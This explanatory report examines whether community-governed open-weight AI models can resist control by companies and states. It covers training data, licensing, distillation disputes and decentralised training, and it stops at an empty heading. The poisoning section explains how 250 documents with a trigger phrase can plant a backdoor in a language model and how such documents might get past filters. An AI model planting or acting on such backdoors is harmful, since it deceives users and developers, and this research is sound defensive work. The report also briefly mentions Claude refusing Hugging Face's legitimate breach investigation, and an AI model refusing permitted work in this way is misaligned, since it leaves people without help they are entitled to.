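# Can a Community-Governed Open-Weight AI Model Resist Control by Companies and States?

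## What a model is made of and what it means to control one

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish their models this way, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters of their strongest systems on their own servers and sell access. Nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied, so open release appeals to people who want AI beyond the control of the few companies and governments that now decide who may use it and how it answers. Some of them also want a community to govern the model, with contributors or members deciding on its data, training, releases and rules. Whether such a model could resist control by companies and states depends on who controls the other things it needs: data, chips, places to run and a way of making decisions.

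### Weights, training and use

A modern language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. The weights are the numbers that set those strengths. During training, when the network gets an example wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little so that the next attempt is closer, and it does this over billions or trillions of examples (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). No programmer writes the resulting rules by hand. Someone with enough hardware needs only the finished weights and a small amount of code to run the model.

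Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network enormous amounts of text, images or other data to produce a base model with broad knowledge but no particular job. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing such a system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, or rewards the model for answers that people prefer. This stage turns the base model into an assistant or a legal drafter, and it is also where developers train a model to refuse certain requests. Fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining, so a group that could never afford to pretrain a model can still change one. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples taken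 from a stronger model.

Inference means running a trained model to get answers from it. Running a large model takes far more computing power than a home computer has, so most people send their questions to a host, which runs the model on its own hardware and sells access or gives it away. The host usually adds other software, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers. People who download the weights get the model without that software.

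### From hosted access to full openness

Bengio and colleagues rank the ways developers share their models from least to most open. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Next come models that people can use only through the company's app, then models that other programs can query through an API (a connection for software), then models that customers can also fine-tune through the API. In all these cases, the company keeps the weights. Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, come next and are the first that users can run on their own computers. More open still are models released with their training data and code but with limits on use, such as BLOOM, a multilingual model from the BigScience research collaboration. The most open models include the same materials and have no limits on use.

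*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as any release whose parameters people can download or run locally, with no conditions on training data, training code, filtering or licence. A fully open model is published with its weights, training data, code and records, so that others can repeat the training. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) gives OLMo, from the American research institute Ai2, as an example. A Swiss public consortium also released the weights, data and training code for a national model that it trained on public supercomputers, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). These models are exceptions. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks for a specific account of training data. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found none that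 provided it.

People who have a model's weights but not its training data can alter the model, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch or look up what its developer included and left out. A licence is a much weaker barrier than a missing dataset. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) points out that Meta's Llama licence restricts use and allows Meta to revoke it. Revoking the licence does not remove the copies that users already have. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports allegations that Llama models had served Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence.

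### Who decides is a separate matter

A community-governed model is one whose data, training, releases and rules are controlled by a body of contributors or members rather than by any one company or state. Most leading open-weight models are not governed this way. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores as of 3 December 2026 and found that the strongest open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and the strongest from the United States was Amazon's Ergo. Kimi matched a level that a closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 93 days earlier; for Ergo the lag was 177 days. People who download these models get performance close to the best on public sale, but they have no vote on the next version.

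Projects without a large company behind them have so far attracted many fewer users. Tan and colleagues compared monthly downloads in May 2025 and found 6 million for one of Meta's Llama models, 900,000 for Pythia, from the research collective EleutherAI, and 29,000 for a version of OLMo. Downloads are a crude measure of use, but that is unlikely to explain a two-hundredfold gap between Llama and OLMo. The main change since then has been the nationality of the companies. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, had open weights, and Mozilla counts seven of those eight as Chinese-built.

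Openness does let more people adapt models. Developers have built more than 170,000 derivative models on Alibaba's Qwen family, according to *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that summarises a report by Hugging Face, the main website for storing and downloading models. But all of those derivatives start from weights that one company chose to make. This is why *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, warns that Europe would only swap one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese open-weight models uncritically.

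*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) describes several ways to govern an open project. Meta alone governs Llama. The Linux AI & Data foundation provides a neutral home for RWKV, a family of language models. The many participants in BigScience shared authority over BLOOM informally. A model can also be fully open without community governance, as with OLMo, which one institute runs. Communities sometimes want control for reasons that conflict with openness. For example, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence meant to keep the recordings with the communities that gave them.

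*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets a very high bar for community governance. Besides open weights, it requires collective governance of the data, computing power, documentation and even energy behind a model. It would be difficult to name a leading model that meets this standard. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026) makes a more useful distinction between consent and governance. A writer may agree to let a developer train on her work and still have no say in who later modifies, deploys or withdraws the model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) considers the choice of data and of the values a model should follow good candidates for community control, and the design of the network a poor one. It places the tests a model must pass before release somewhere in between, because they mix value judgements with technical ones. A realistic community-governed model would therefore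 leave many decisions to its engineers.

### Four powers and where they lie

Control over a model consists of four powers: restricting who can get or use it, censoring what it answers, retraining it to change how it behaves, and halting its operation. When a model is available only as a hosted service, one company has all four powers, and a government that can give that company orders has them indirectly.

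These powers can take effect without anyone deciding to use them. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. The shortage of chips restricted access, just as a ban would have. Moonshot's plan to publish the weights offered a way round the shortage, since other organisations could then host the model on their own machines.

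A host can censor a model by filtering users' questions and the model's answers, but anyone who runs the published weights elsewhere avoids the filter. A developer can also train refusals or a political slant into the weights, and every copy then has them until someone retrains that copy.

A control point is a stage in a model's lifecycle where one party can use one or more of these powers. A typical leading open-weight model has roughly the following control points.

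| Control point | Restrict | Censor | Retrain | Halt | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Refuse data to some developers | Leave out topics or favour one view | Supply or withhold examples for the next version | No hold on a finished model | The developer; owners of text and images |
| Training hardware | Decide who can pretrain a large model | Little direct hold | Decide who can make a major new version | Stop a training run, but not a finished model | Large companies; cloud providers; states that fund chips or limit their sale |
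| Publication | Keep weights private, set a licence, remove files from a hub | Choose which version to publish | Withhold the data and code others would need | End future releases, but not existing copies | The developer; model hubs; the state where they operate |
| Retraining | Train in refusals for some kinds of use | Add or remove refusals and slants | Change the weights directly | No direct hold | Anyone with a copy, some data and enough hardware |
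| Inference hardware and hosts | Turn away customers or raise prices | Filter questions and answers | Replace the model with an altered one | Switch off their own machines | Cloud companies and other hosts; users, for small models |
| Decision-making | Set terms of access | Set rules on content | Approve or reject new versions | Tell those under its authority to stop | Company managers; in a community project, a foundation or its members |

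Publishing the weights lets outsiders retrain the model and lets anyone with the hardware host it. Once a model runs on other people's machines, its developer can no longer monitor how they use it, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) observed. Publishing the weights doesn't change who controls the data and training hardware. The developer also still decides whether to publish again, and Tan and colleagues stress that Meta or any similar company can stop releasing models whenever it likes.

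Inference is the easiest row to overlook. Tan and colleagues call weights on their own "inert", because few people have the equipment and skill to run a large model, and everyone else must rely on a small number of hosting companies. People who want to avoid depending on a host can run a smaller model, which can still be capable but will be weaker than the leading ones. Mozilla finds that the best model able to run on a single server scores ten points below the overall leader on a common index of ability, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scores twenty-three points below. The leader stood about three points above the best open model of any size.

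### Three meanings of "uncontrollable"

People who call a model uncontrollable may mean any of three things, and arguments about the subject often slide from one to another.

People who say an open-weight model resists control may mean that nobody can recall it. This irrevocability follows from publication alone. A model hub can remove the files, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues note that determined users can still find copies that others have stored or posted elsewhere.

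They may mean that no single party can change the shared version of the model that most users follow, because changing it requires the agreement of many parties. Whether this is true depends on how the project makes decisions, regardless of what it has published.

Or they may mean that no one can stop it. That is a claim about a running service, which would have to keep answering even after some of its operators switched off their machines.

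Kimi K3 is uncontrollable only in the first of these senses. Because Moonshot published the weights, neither the company nor the Chinese government can recall them or shut down every copy. But Moonshot alone decided what went into the successor, K3.1 Pro, and anyone with a copy of K3 can retrain that copy without permission. Each machine that runs the model also has an owner who can turn it off, which ends the service for customers who rely on that owner. A service that can survive the departure of any one operator needs a network built for that purpose, and such a network creates what researchers call the no-off problem.

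Community governance addresses the second sense of control but doesn't guarantee the others. If a cooperative's members voted on every change to a model but stored its only copy with one cloud company, that company could quickly end the project.

### Why anyone would want this, and why others object

People want such a model first because they depend on a few suppliers. Customers saw how exposed they were in June 2026, when Anthropic took its two strongest models offline after a US order to bar foreigners from them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that a market of a few closed providers would concentrate too much power and let those firms shape the rules meant to bind them. It also reports that when Hugging Face investigated a break-in to its systems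 in July 2026, Anthropic's models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated the analysis of an attack like an attack. Hugging Face made progress after turning to a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Another reason is political pressure on what models say. China's 2023 rules for generative AI services largely concern matters such as content control, and Özcan and colleagues note that they cover both open and closed models, so a Chinese developer may have shaped a model's answers to suit the state before anyone downloads it. Open weights let others try to undo that, and community governance might prevent it. The evidence is better for open weights than for community governance, since one company made GLM-5.2. Some advocates also have a financial interest in open weights. Microsoft (2026) published a companies' letter calling for them in the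 name of "greater control over the technology they rely on", and it rents out the computers on which such models run.

The objection is that nobody can correct or withdraw a faulty or dangerous model once its weights are public. A company that finds a flaw in a hosted model can repair it for every user at once. The publisher of an open-weight model can only release a new version. Bengio and colleagues point out that it cannot make anyone adopt that version, and that products built on the old copies inherit the flaw. Malicious users can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, and Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened them by accident, with changes that standard tests often missed. Community governance could slow the response to a flaw, since members would have to agree that there was a problem before acting. The strength of the objection depends on what the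 model can do, which is the central issue in the dispute over open release. Bengio and colleagues accept that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of publishing the weights may outweigh the added risk.

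## Training data: who can shape, poison or withhold it

A community that starts from a company's weights inherits that company's choices of training data, usually without knowing what they were. To make those choices itself, the community needs its own data pipeline. This involves collecting text, checking that the community is allowed to use it, filtering out unwanted material, and mixing the remaining sources in chosen proportions. The last step is choosing examples for fine-tuning. Large models now train on trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

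### Collecting text

Most training text comes from the web, and much of it from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has copied web pages for years and lets anyone download the copies. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Swiss consortium trained the first version of its national model. The training data included several English web datasets with different names, all of which were overlapping selections from Common Crawl. Projects that look independent can therefore share a single supplier.

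Companies have influence at the next step, because few projects clean the raw archive themselves. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists the training text for the successor model of October 2026. One Hugging Face dataset supplied 47.5% of the text in the first two stages of training, and datasets from the chipmaker Nvidia supplied 22.3% in the third. Neither company can take back copies that the Swiss team already holds, but if they stopped publishing datasets, the team would have to find newer text elsewhere or clean it alone.

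Communities can collect training data themselves. According to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, more than 1,000 people from 66 nations took part in BigScience, which built its own dataset, ROOTS, to train its language model, BLOOM. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection that researchers from universities, nonprofits and companies assembled from 30 sources. For one source, they hand-picked over 2,000 YouTube channels and transcribed more than 470,000 hours of speech. Collecting data takes patience and storage but no huge cluster of chips, so it is the step where a community can most easily replace a company.

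### Which text a project may use

Open projects follow one of two rules about permission. Under the stricter rule, they use a text only if its owner has already allowed anyone to reuse it. Kandpal and colleagues applied this rule to the Common Pile, which contains public domain works and works under licences that let anyone use, change and share them for any purpose. They excluded works whose licences forbid commercial use or adaptation. They also rejected whole sources, including the scholarly index OpenAlex, because of "licence laundering", in which someone reposts a protected work under a licence they had no right to grant.

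*Common Corpus* (2025) presents a similar collection backed by the French Ministry of Culture and nonprofits such as Mozilla. It is nearly as large and covers more languages. Kandpal and colleagues object that it includes OpenAlex and does not keep full licence information for every document.

The looser rule allows any text on the open web unless the owner has objected. Owners usually object through robots.txt, a file listing the pages that automated crawlers should leave alone. Most dataset builders who respect these files check them only when crawling, so if an owner objects later, the site's pages stay in the older copies. Hernández-Cano and colleagues applied later objections to the older copies too. They checked the January 2025 robots.txt files of the million largest English domains and the million largest non-English domains in their sources, then removed all pages, back to 2013,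 from the sites that blocked AI crawlers. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the rest.

How a dataset treats site owners who have stated no preference affects its size far more than whether it honours objections. Xu and colleagues report that MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with their images, would have lost about 96% of its material if they had accepted only domains whose robots.txt rules they had on file. Excluding only the domains known to object removed about 2%. Nearly all of the material comes from owners who have said nothing either way.

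A dataset's licence does not settle whether the documents in it may be used, either. *Dolma* (2024) describes the three-trillion-token English corpus that Ai2 built for its first OLMo models and released under the ODC-By licence. Kandpal and colleagues point out that ODC-By covers the collection and leaves the copyright in each document with its author. The same licence covers FineWeb, one of the main sources for Apertus. Anyone can inspect these corpora, but most of the people who wrote the documents never agreed to their use.

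| Corpus | Size | Rule for admitting text | Results of training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | 7.6 terabytes | Public domain or open licence | Best of the openly licensed corpora in a controlled test in English |
| Common Corpus | 7.4 terabytes | Similar licences, with gaps in the records | Behind the Common Pile in the same test |
| Dolma | 3 trillion tokens | Web pages, papers, code and books; open licence on the collection only | Basis of the first OLMo models |
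| Apertus 1.0 | 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages | Open web, minus sites that had opted out | Among the strongest fully open models in multilingual tests |
| Apertus 1.5 | 2 to 4 trillion further tokens | Same rule, extended to images and audio | Smaller model leads fully open models of its class on knowledge and following instructions |

To measure how much ability a model loses under the stricter rule, Kandpal and colleagues trained otherwise identical small models on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. The model trained on the Common Pile beat those trained on other openly licensed corpora on every test. The model trained on FineWeb, which is unlicensed, won most tests, but the Common Pile model did better on school and scientific knowledge. The Common Pile model was weak on everyday common sense, perhaps because personal blogs and writing about hobbies and sport rarely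 carry an open licence.

They then trained two larger models, called Comma, on one and two trillion tokens. These performed about as well as 2023 and 2024 models, such as Llama 2, that had similar training budgets and used unlicensed text. But Alibaba trained Qwen3, a model of about the same size, on 36 trillion tokens, and it beat Comma on most tests. The Common Pile has far less text than that, and the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach two trillion tokens. So a community that insists on prior permission can build a competent small model today, but it will run out of text long before a company does. The looser rule gave Apertus far more text, but Xu and colleagues still say that fully open models are less capable than open-weight ones.

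### Withholding

Owners of text have become less willing to give it away. Kandpal and colleagues note that the number of websites blocking AI crawlers rose sharply from mid-2023. A robots.txt block is only a request to crawlers, and developers who ignore it can still collect the pages. Such blocks therefore mainly restrict the projects that honour them, and a community that publishes its data has little choice but to do so.

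Large companies can also pay for data. OpenAI signed content deals with both News Corp and Reddit in 2024. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote pretraining data, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. A fully open project would struggle to make such deals even if it had the money, because it has to publish its training data, and a publisher that sells access to its archive has little reason to let the buyer give the archive away.

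Rights holders have also brought numerous suits against developers, with possible damages in the billions. A published dataset shows rights holders exactly what a developer copied, whereas a company that releases only weights leaves them to guess. Hernández-Cano and colleagues refer to allegations that many open-weight models contain large amounts of illegally obtained material. The law therefore gives developers a reason to keep their training data secret, and it exposes the most transparent projects to lawsuits first.

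Rights holders have also used takedown notices under US copyright law to get datasets removed, including the Pile, an early open corpus from EleutherAI. Such removals make a dataset harder to find and riskier to host. But the Pile was still in use in 2025, when Kandpal and colleagues trained a comparison model on it. Once people have copied a dataset, it is about as hard to recall as released model weights.

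Owners of text face the same problem once training is over. Apertus 1.5 continues from the weights of Apertus 1.0, so an owner who opts out between the two versions keeps her pages out of the new training data, but the new model still inherits what the old one learned from them. The Swiss team reduced the harm by leaving random tokens out of the scoring during training, which makes it hard for a model to learn long passages word for word. In their tests, this suppressed verbatim recall even of passages that had appeared 128 times.

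Community projects may have a source of training data that companies lack. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) suggests that people might let a model learn from private conversations or car data if the data never left their own machines. This could provide far more text than the public web. But only the contributors could check that data, which is a serious drawback when some of them may be hostile.

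### Filtering and mixing

Filters determine which of the available pages a model learns from, and a few people can make that choice for many projects at once. The FineWeb team's classifier for "educational" pages filtered two of the main English datasets in Apertus 1.0, and one of them, DCLM-Edu, later supplied the 47.5% share in Apertus 1.5. Some quality ratings also depend on companies' models. Hernández-Cano and colleagues rated computer code with a classifier trained on ratings by Alibaba's Qwen-Coder2.5.

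Some filtering choices are openly arbitrary. The Swiss team scored documents in nine languages for abuse and removed the worst 5% in each, regardless of how much abusive text that language contained. Other developers filter for safety, for example by removing dangerous technical knowledge. The Swiss team has published its classifiers and code, so anyone can see what they remove, and a community could debate and vote on rules like these.

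Deciding how much of each source to use is harder to hand over to a community. Patents were Kandpal and colleagues' second-largest source, so a model trained on the sources in their natural proportions would have seen a great deal of patent text. To set better proportions, they trained a separate small model on each large source and gave more weight to the sources that produced better models. Xu and colleagues used a similar trial for new datasets: a candidate replaced 30% of the data in the last phase of a small training run, and the team accepted it only if the scores improved. Members of a community can propose datasets and choose the tests, but whoever owns the computers runs the trials. Without trials, members would have to guess which data improves the model when they vote.

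Mistakes at this step are easy to miss. Xu and colleagues had to discard their first run of the smaller Apertus 1.5 model because the launch scripts had left out the best English text, the mathematics and the code. The datasets were scattered across personal folders with no master list. The team noticed the omission because the model's scores fell. An insider who deliberately left out a subject that no test covered would have been less likely to be caught.

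### Poisoning and propaganda

Outsiders can also influence a model by planting text where developers will collect it. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a larger corpus dilutes such text enough to make it harmless (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They tried to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a chosen trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. If the attack worked, the model would produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise.

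The team trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). Each size was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. They trained three models for every combination, 72 in total.

The success of the poisoning depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the corpus. One hundred poisoned documents failed, but 250 succeeded at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

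In a follow-up test, the team resumed training a Pythia model and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. They could do this because EleutherAI had published the model's code and intermediate versions. The number of poisoned examples again determined whether the attack succeeded. Further training on clean text weakened the backdoor, but slowly and at an uneven rate. The team also fine-tuned a small Llama model to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present, and there too the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their proportion.

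These results do not carry over directly to the largest models. The biggest run used 260 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Apertus. If 250 documents were still enough at that scale, they would make up about three tokens in every hundred million. The experimenters also put their documents straight into the training set. A real attacker's documents would have to get through filters that remove near-duplicates and, in some pipelines, all but the highest-quality tenth of pages. A quality filter would probably reject gibberish but might well accept a fluent article with a hidden trigger.

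A pipeline open to any contributor is vulnerable because 250 documents can be enough to poison a model. One person could write that many in a few days, whereas voting systems assume that an attacker needs a large share of the votes. Spot checks would not help much, since a reviewer who read 10,000 documents chosen at random from a billion would have about one chance in 400 of seeing any of the 250. The project would do better to record who supplied each document, hold back contributions from newcomers and finish training on a small set checked by people it trusts.

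Companies also train on the public web, which anyone can edit or add to, so an open pipeline is less of a departure than it sounds. Openness adds more risk of poisoning at the fine-tuning stage, where a project might accept examples directly from volunteers. Publishing the corpus and its filters lets attackers test their documents against those filters, but it also means that once someone discovers a trigger, anybody can search the data for its source and retrain the model without it. If the data is secret, users have to wait for the developer to do this.

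A government can influence a corpus without hidden triggers by publishing a great deal of ordinary text. The poisoning experiment provides little evidence of how well this works, because making a model produce gibberish is a different task from changing how it describes a war. For their open corpus, Hernández-Cano and colleagues applied no quality or abuse filter outside the 20 languages with the most text, because the others had too little to spare. This leaves the corpus exposed in languages with few websites, where a busy state broadcaster could supply a large part of the text.

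Strict licensing also favours official text, without any ill intent. Works by US federal employees are in the public domain, and Britain publishes its parliamentary debates under an open licence. The Common Pile therefore includes large amounts of both, along with court decisions, regulations and patents. Kandpal and colleagues describe KL3M, a corpus with even stricter licence rules, as almost entirely government documents. A community that chooses its data to escape state influence could end up training its model mostly on government records.

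### Learning from a stronger model

The examples used after pretraining are few, but they have a large effect, and the best ones are expensive. People can write them. The Swiss team made its own set in Romansh, a national language of Switzerland that large companies have little reason to serve. For mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning, developers increasingly train their model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation.

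Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists what rivals tried to get from its Claude models. They collected finished answers to copy, along with step-by-step reasoning. They also had Claude write practice tasks and grade other answers, so they could use the grades to reward their own models. One company asked for harmless replies to politically sensitive questions, apparently to teach its own model to avoid such subjects.

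Anthropic's terms forbid this, and the company does not sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies of breaking both rules, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic said it traced the campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and the pattern of the prompts, because thousands of near-identical prompts about one narrow skill are unusual in normal use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

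More accusations followed. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, reported the largest in June, and Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported one against Moonshot in September. All the figures come from the accusers, and they count exchanges, which are weak evidence of how much the resulting models improved. DeepSeek's total is much smaller than the others, but fine-tuning can work with far fewer examples than that.

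Whether this is theft depends on which part of the conduct is meant. Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and objects to the fake accounts and to what it sees as the copying of dangerous abilities without safeguards. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who regards the charges as an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Nvidia's copy of the companies' letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft also published, defends distillation as a technique and asks for targeted legal remedies against unlawful extraction. Garry Tan, who heads the start-up investor Y Combinator, went further and suggested "an American distillation regime", according to Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models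 Too?* (2026).

The case against the fake accounts is strong, if the evidence is as Anthropic describes it. The claim that a model's answers are themselves stolen property is much weaker, and it comes from an industry that routinely trains on other people's writing without asking or paying them. Even so, the dispute is now between states. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) was among the calls for a response after the release of Kimi K3. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that by September China was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

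Companies have made distillation harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods cut the data harvested by 90 to 99%. One measure stops customers from editing the conversation around Claude's recorded reasoning, though Anthropic acknowledges that such editing also has legitimate uses. Martindale notes that distillers can buy conversations other people have had with the models, which is harder to prevent. A community could ask its members to donate their conversations, but the companies' terms might still forbid training on them.

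An open project that gives up closed teachers can still distil open-weight models whose licences permit it, and open projects already train on model-written text. *Olmo 3* (2025) includes synthetic mathematics in a 100-billion-token stage late in its training. But a project that distils another model picks up its teacher's habits and political slant, and perhaps its legal troubles. If OpenAI and Anthropic are right that Moonshot distilled their models, a community that distils Kimi is learning indirectly from GPT and Claude, and better defences at the American companies would slow Kimi's progress too.

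Kandpal and colleagues excluded all synthetic text because it is unclear who may license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work. This keeps a project out of the licensing dispute but can slow its progress. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that the founder of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, barred his researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress. ByteDance could make up some of the lost progress with its own chips and staff, which a volunteer project cannot do.

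## Training a model on many owners' computers

Even with its own data, a community needs many chips to pretrain a model. If it rents them all from one cloud company, that company can stop the training. Several start-ups have instead trained models on computers that belong to many different owners and communicate over the ordinary internet. By 2026, this method had produced a model about as good as the leading open-weight models of 2023. But every run so far has relied on some central organisation, and the largest used about a thousandth of the computing power needed to train a leading company model of 2025.

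### Why training usually needs one data centre

At each step of training, the chips process a batch of text and compute the gradient, a list of numbers used to adjust the weights, with one number per weight. To share the work, developers give each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different part of the batch. The groups average their gradients so that every copy receives the same adjustment. No group can start the next step until this exchange ends, so on a slow connection the chips spend most of their time waiting.

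Each copy of a large model is too big for one chip, so the chips that share it must also constantly exchange intermediate results. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) puts the speed of links between chips in one machine at hundreds of gigabytes per second, and between machines in a data centre at tens. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives a typical home upload speed of about 60 megabits per second, which is thousands of times slower than the links between machines in a data centre.

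Working in lockstep also makes a training run fragile. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, and Avraham and colleagues note that the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Meta could replace the faulty part and restart from a saved copy. If volunteers left every few minutes and each departure forced a restart, the run would make no progress.

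A worker's connection speed can make training impractically slow. If a model has 100 billion weights and each entry in the gradient takes up two bytes, the gradient is 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. At 100 megabits per second, a worker needs 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, to send it, and must also receive the other workers' results. Over 100,000 steps, uploading alone would take about 51 years.

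### Exchanging updates less often

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, showed that workers can go hundreds of steps without contacting each other. The team worked at Google DeepMind, and the name stands for Distributed Low-Communication training. A worker here can be one machine or a whole cluster. Each round goes as follows:

1. All K workers start from the same shared weights, θ.
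2. Each worker trains its own copy on its own share of the data for H steps. Worker i ends up with its own weights, θᵢ.
3. Each worker subtracts its final weights from the shared ones, and the workers average the results. This average is the outer gradient: Δ = (1/K) Σ (θ − θᵢ).
4. A momentum step updates the shared weights. It first adds the outer gradient to a fading memory of earlier ones, v ← μv + Δ, and then sets θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv). The number μ, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly the memory fades, and η sets the size of the step.
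5. All workers receive the new θ and begin the next round.

If a weight has a shared value of 1.00 and two workers finish a round with 0.90 and 0.94, they have lowered it by 0.10 and 0.06. The outer gradient is the average of these changes, 0.08. Plain averaging would set the weight to 0.92, but momentum lowers it further if earlier rounds also lowered it. Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging performed poorly and that momentum made the method work well.

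The main test of DiLoCo used eight workers and a model with 150 million weights. After 24,000 ordinary training steps, the workers trained the model for 64,000 more, synchronising every 500. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, against 15.30 for ordinary training with the same amount of data and computation. Lower perplexity means the model predicts unseen text better. Synchronising every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. The method also worked when each worker's data covered different subjects, which would suit a community whose members bring their own text.

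The largest model in those tests had 400 million weights, and training becomes less efficient as workers are added, which is hard to see in small tests. Epoch AI calculates, from the experiments in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), that going from one worker to eight is like cutting the computing power by a factor of 1.5. If that trend held, a run with 10,000 workers would need six times as much computation as a central one to produce an equally good model.

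Synchronising less often reduces the number of uploads, and compression makes each upload smaller. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a method called SparseLoCo, which divides the changes into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest from each. Each value takes two bits, plus twelve bits to record its position. The worker keeps whatever it did not send and adds most of it to the next round's changes, so small adjustments arrive late but are mostly not lost. A block shrinks from 65,536 bits to 896, a 73-fold saving. (Lidin and colleagues give the figure as 146 because they compare with four-byte numbers.)

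For the model with 100 billion weights, the savings over 100,000 steps would be:

| Method | Size of one update | Number of uploads | Total upload time at 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, uncompressed | 200 GB | 100,000 | 51 years |
| Every step, compressed | 2.7 GB | 100,000 | 253 days |
| Every 500 steps, uncompressed | 200 GB | 200 | 37 days |
| Every 30 steps, compressed | 2.7 GB | 3,333 | 8 days |
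| Every 500 steps, compressed | 2.7 GB | 200 | 12 hours |

Covenant-72B, the largest finished model from this kind of training, used compression and synchronised every 30 steps. Each worker also has to download the other workers' updates, which takes more time. Streaming DiLoCo, a later version of the DiLoCo algorithm, avoids much of the delay by sending different parts of the model at different times while training continues.

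### Splitting the model between owners

DiLoCo on its own requires every worker to hold the entire model. For Covenant-72B, this meant at least eight Nvidia B200 chips per participant. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, puts the price of that hardware at about $50 an hour and complains that "almost no one can join". His company, Macrocosmos, is developing a rival approach, so he has an interest in making this point, but the price supports it.

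The alternative is to divide the model's layers into stages and give each participant one stage. Text passes through the participants' machines in order, and the corrections pass back in the opposite direction. Each participant needs only enough memory for its own stage, so a gaming computer can help train a model too large to fit on it. However, the machines must now exchange data for every piece of text. Avraham and colleagues at the start-up Pluralis Research compress this traffic about a hundredfold by representing the data sent between stages in far fewer dimensions. Macrocosmos cut each transfer from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2.

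Splitting a model also affects who controls it after training, because a participant who holds only one stage cannot run the model alone. Pluralis hopes to make this permanent by building models that nobody can extract from the network.

### Who coordinates the work

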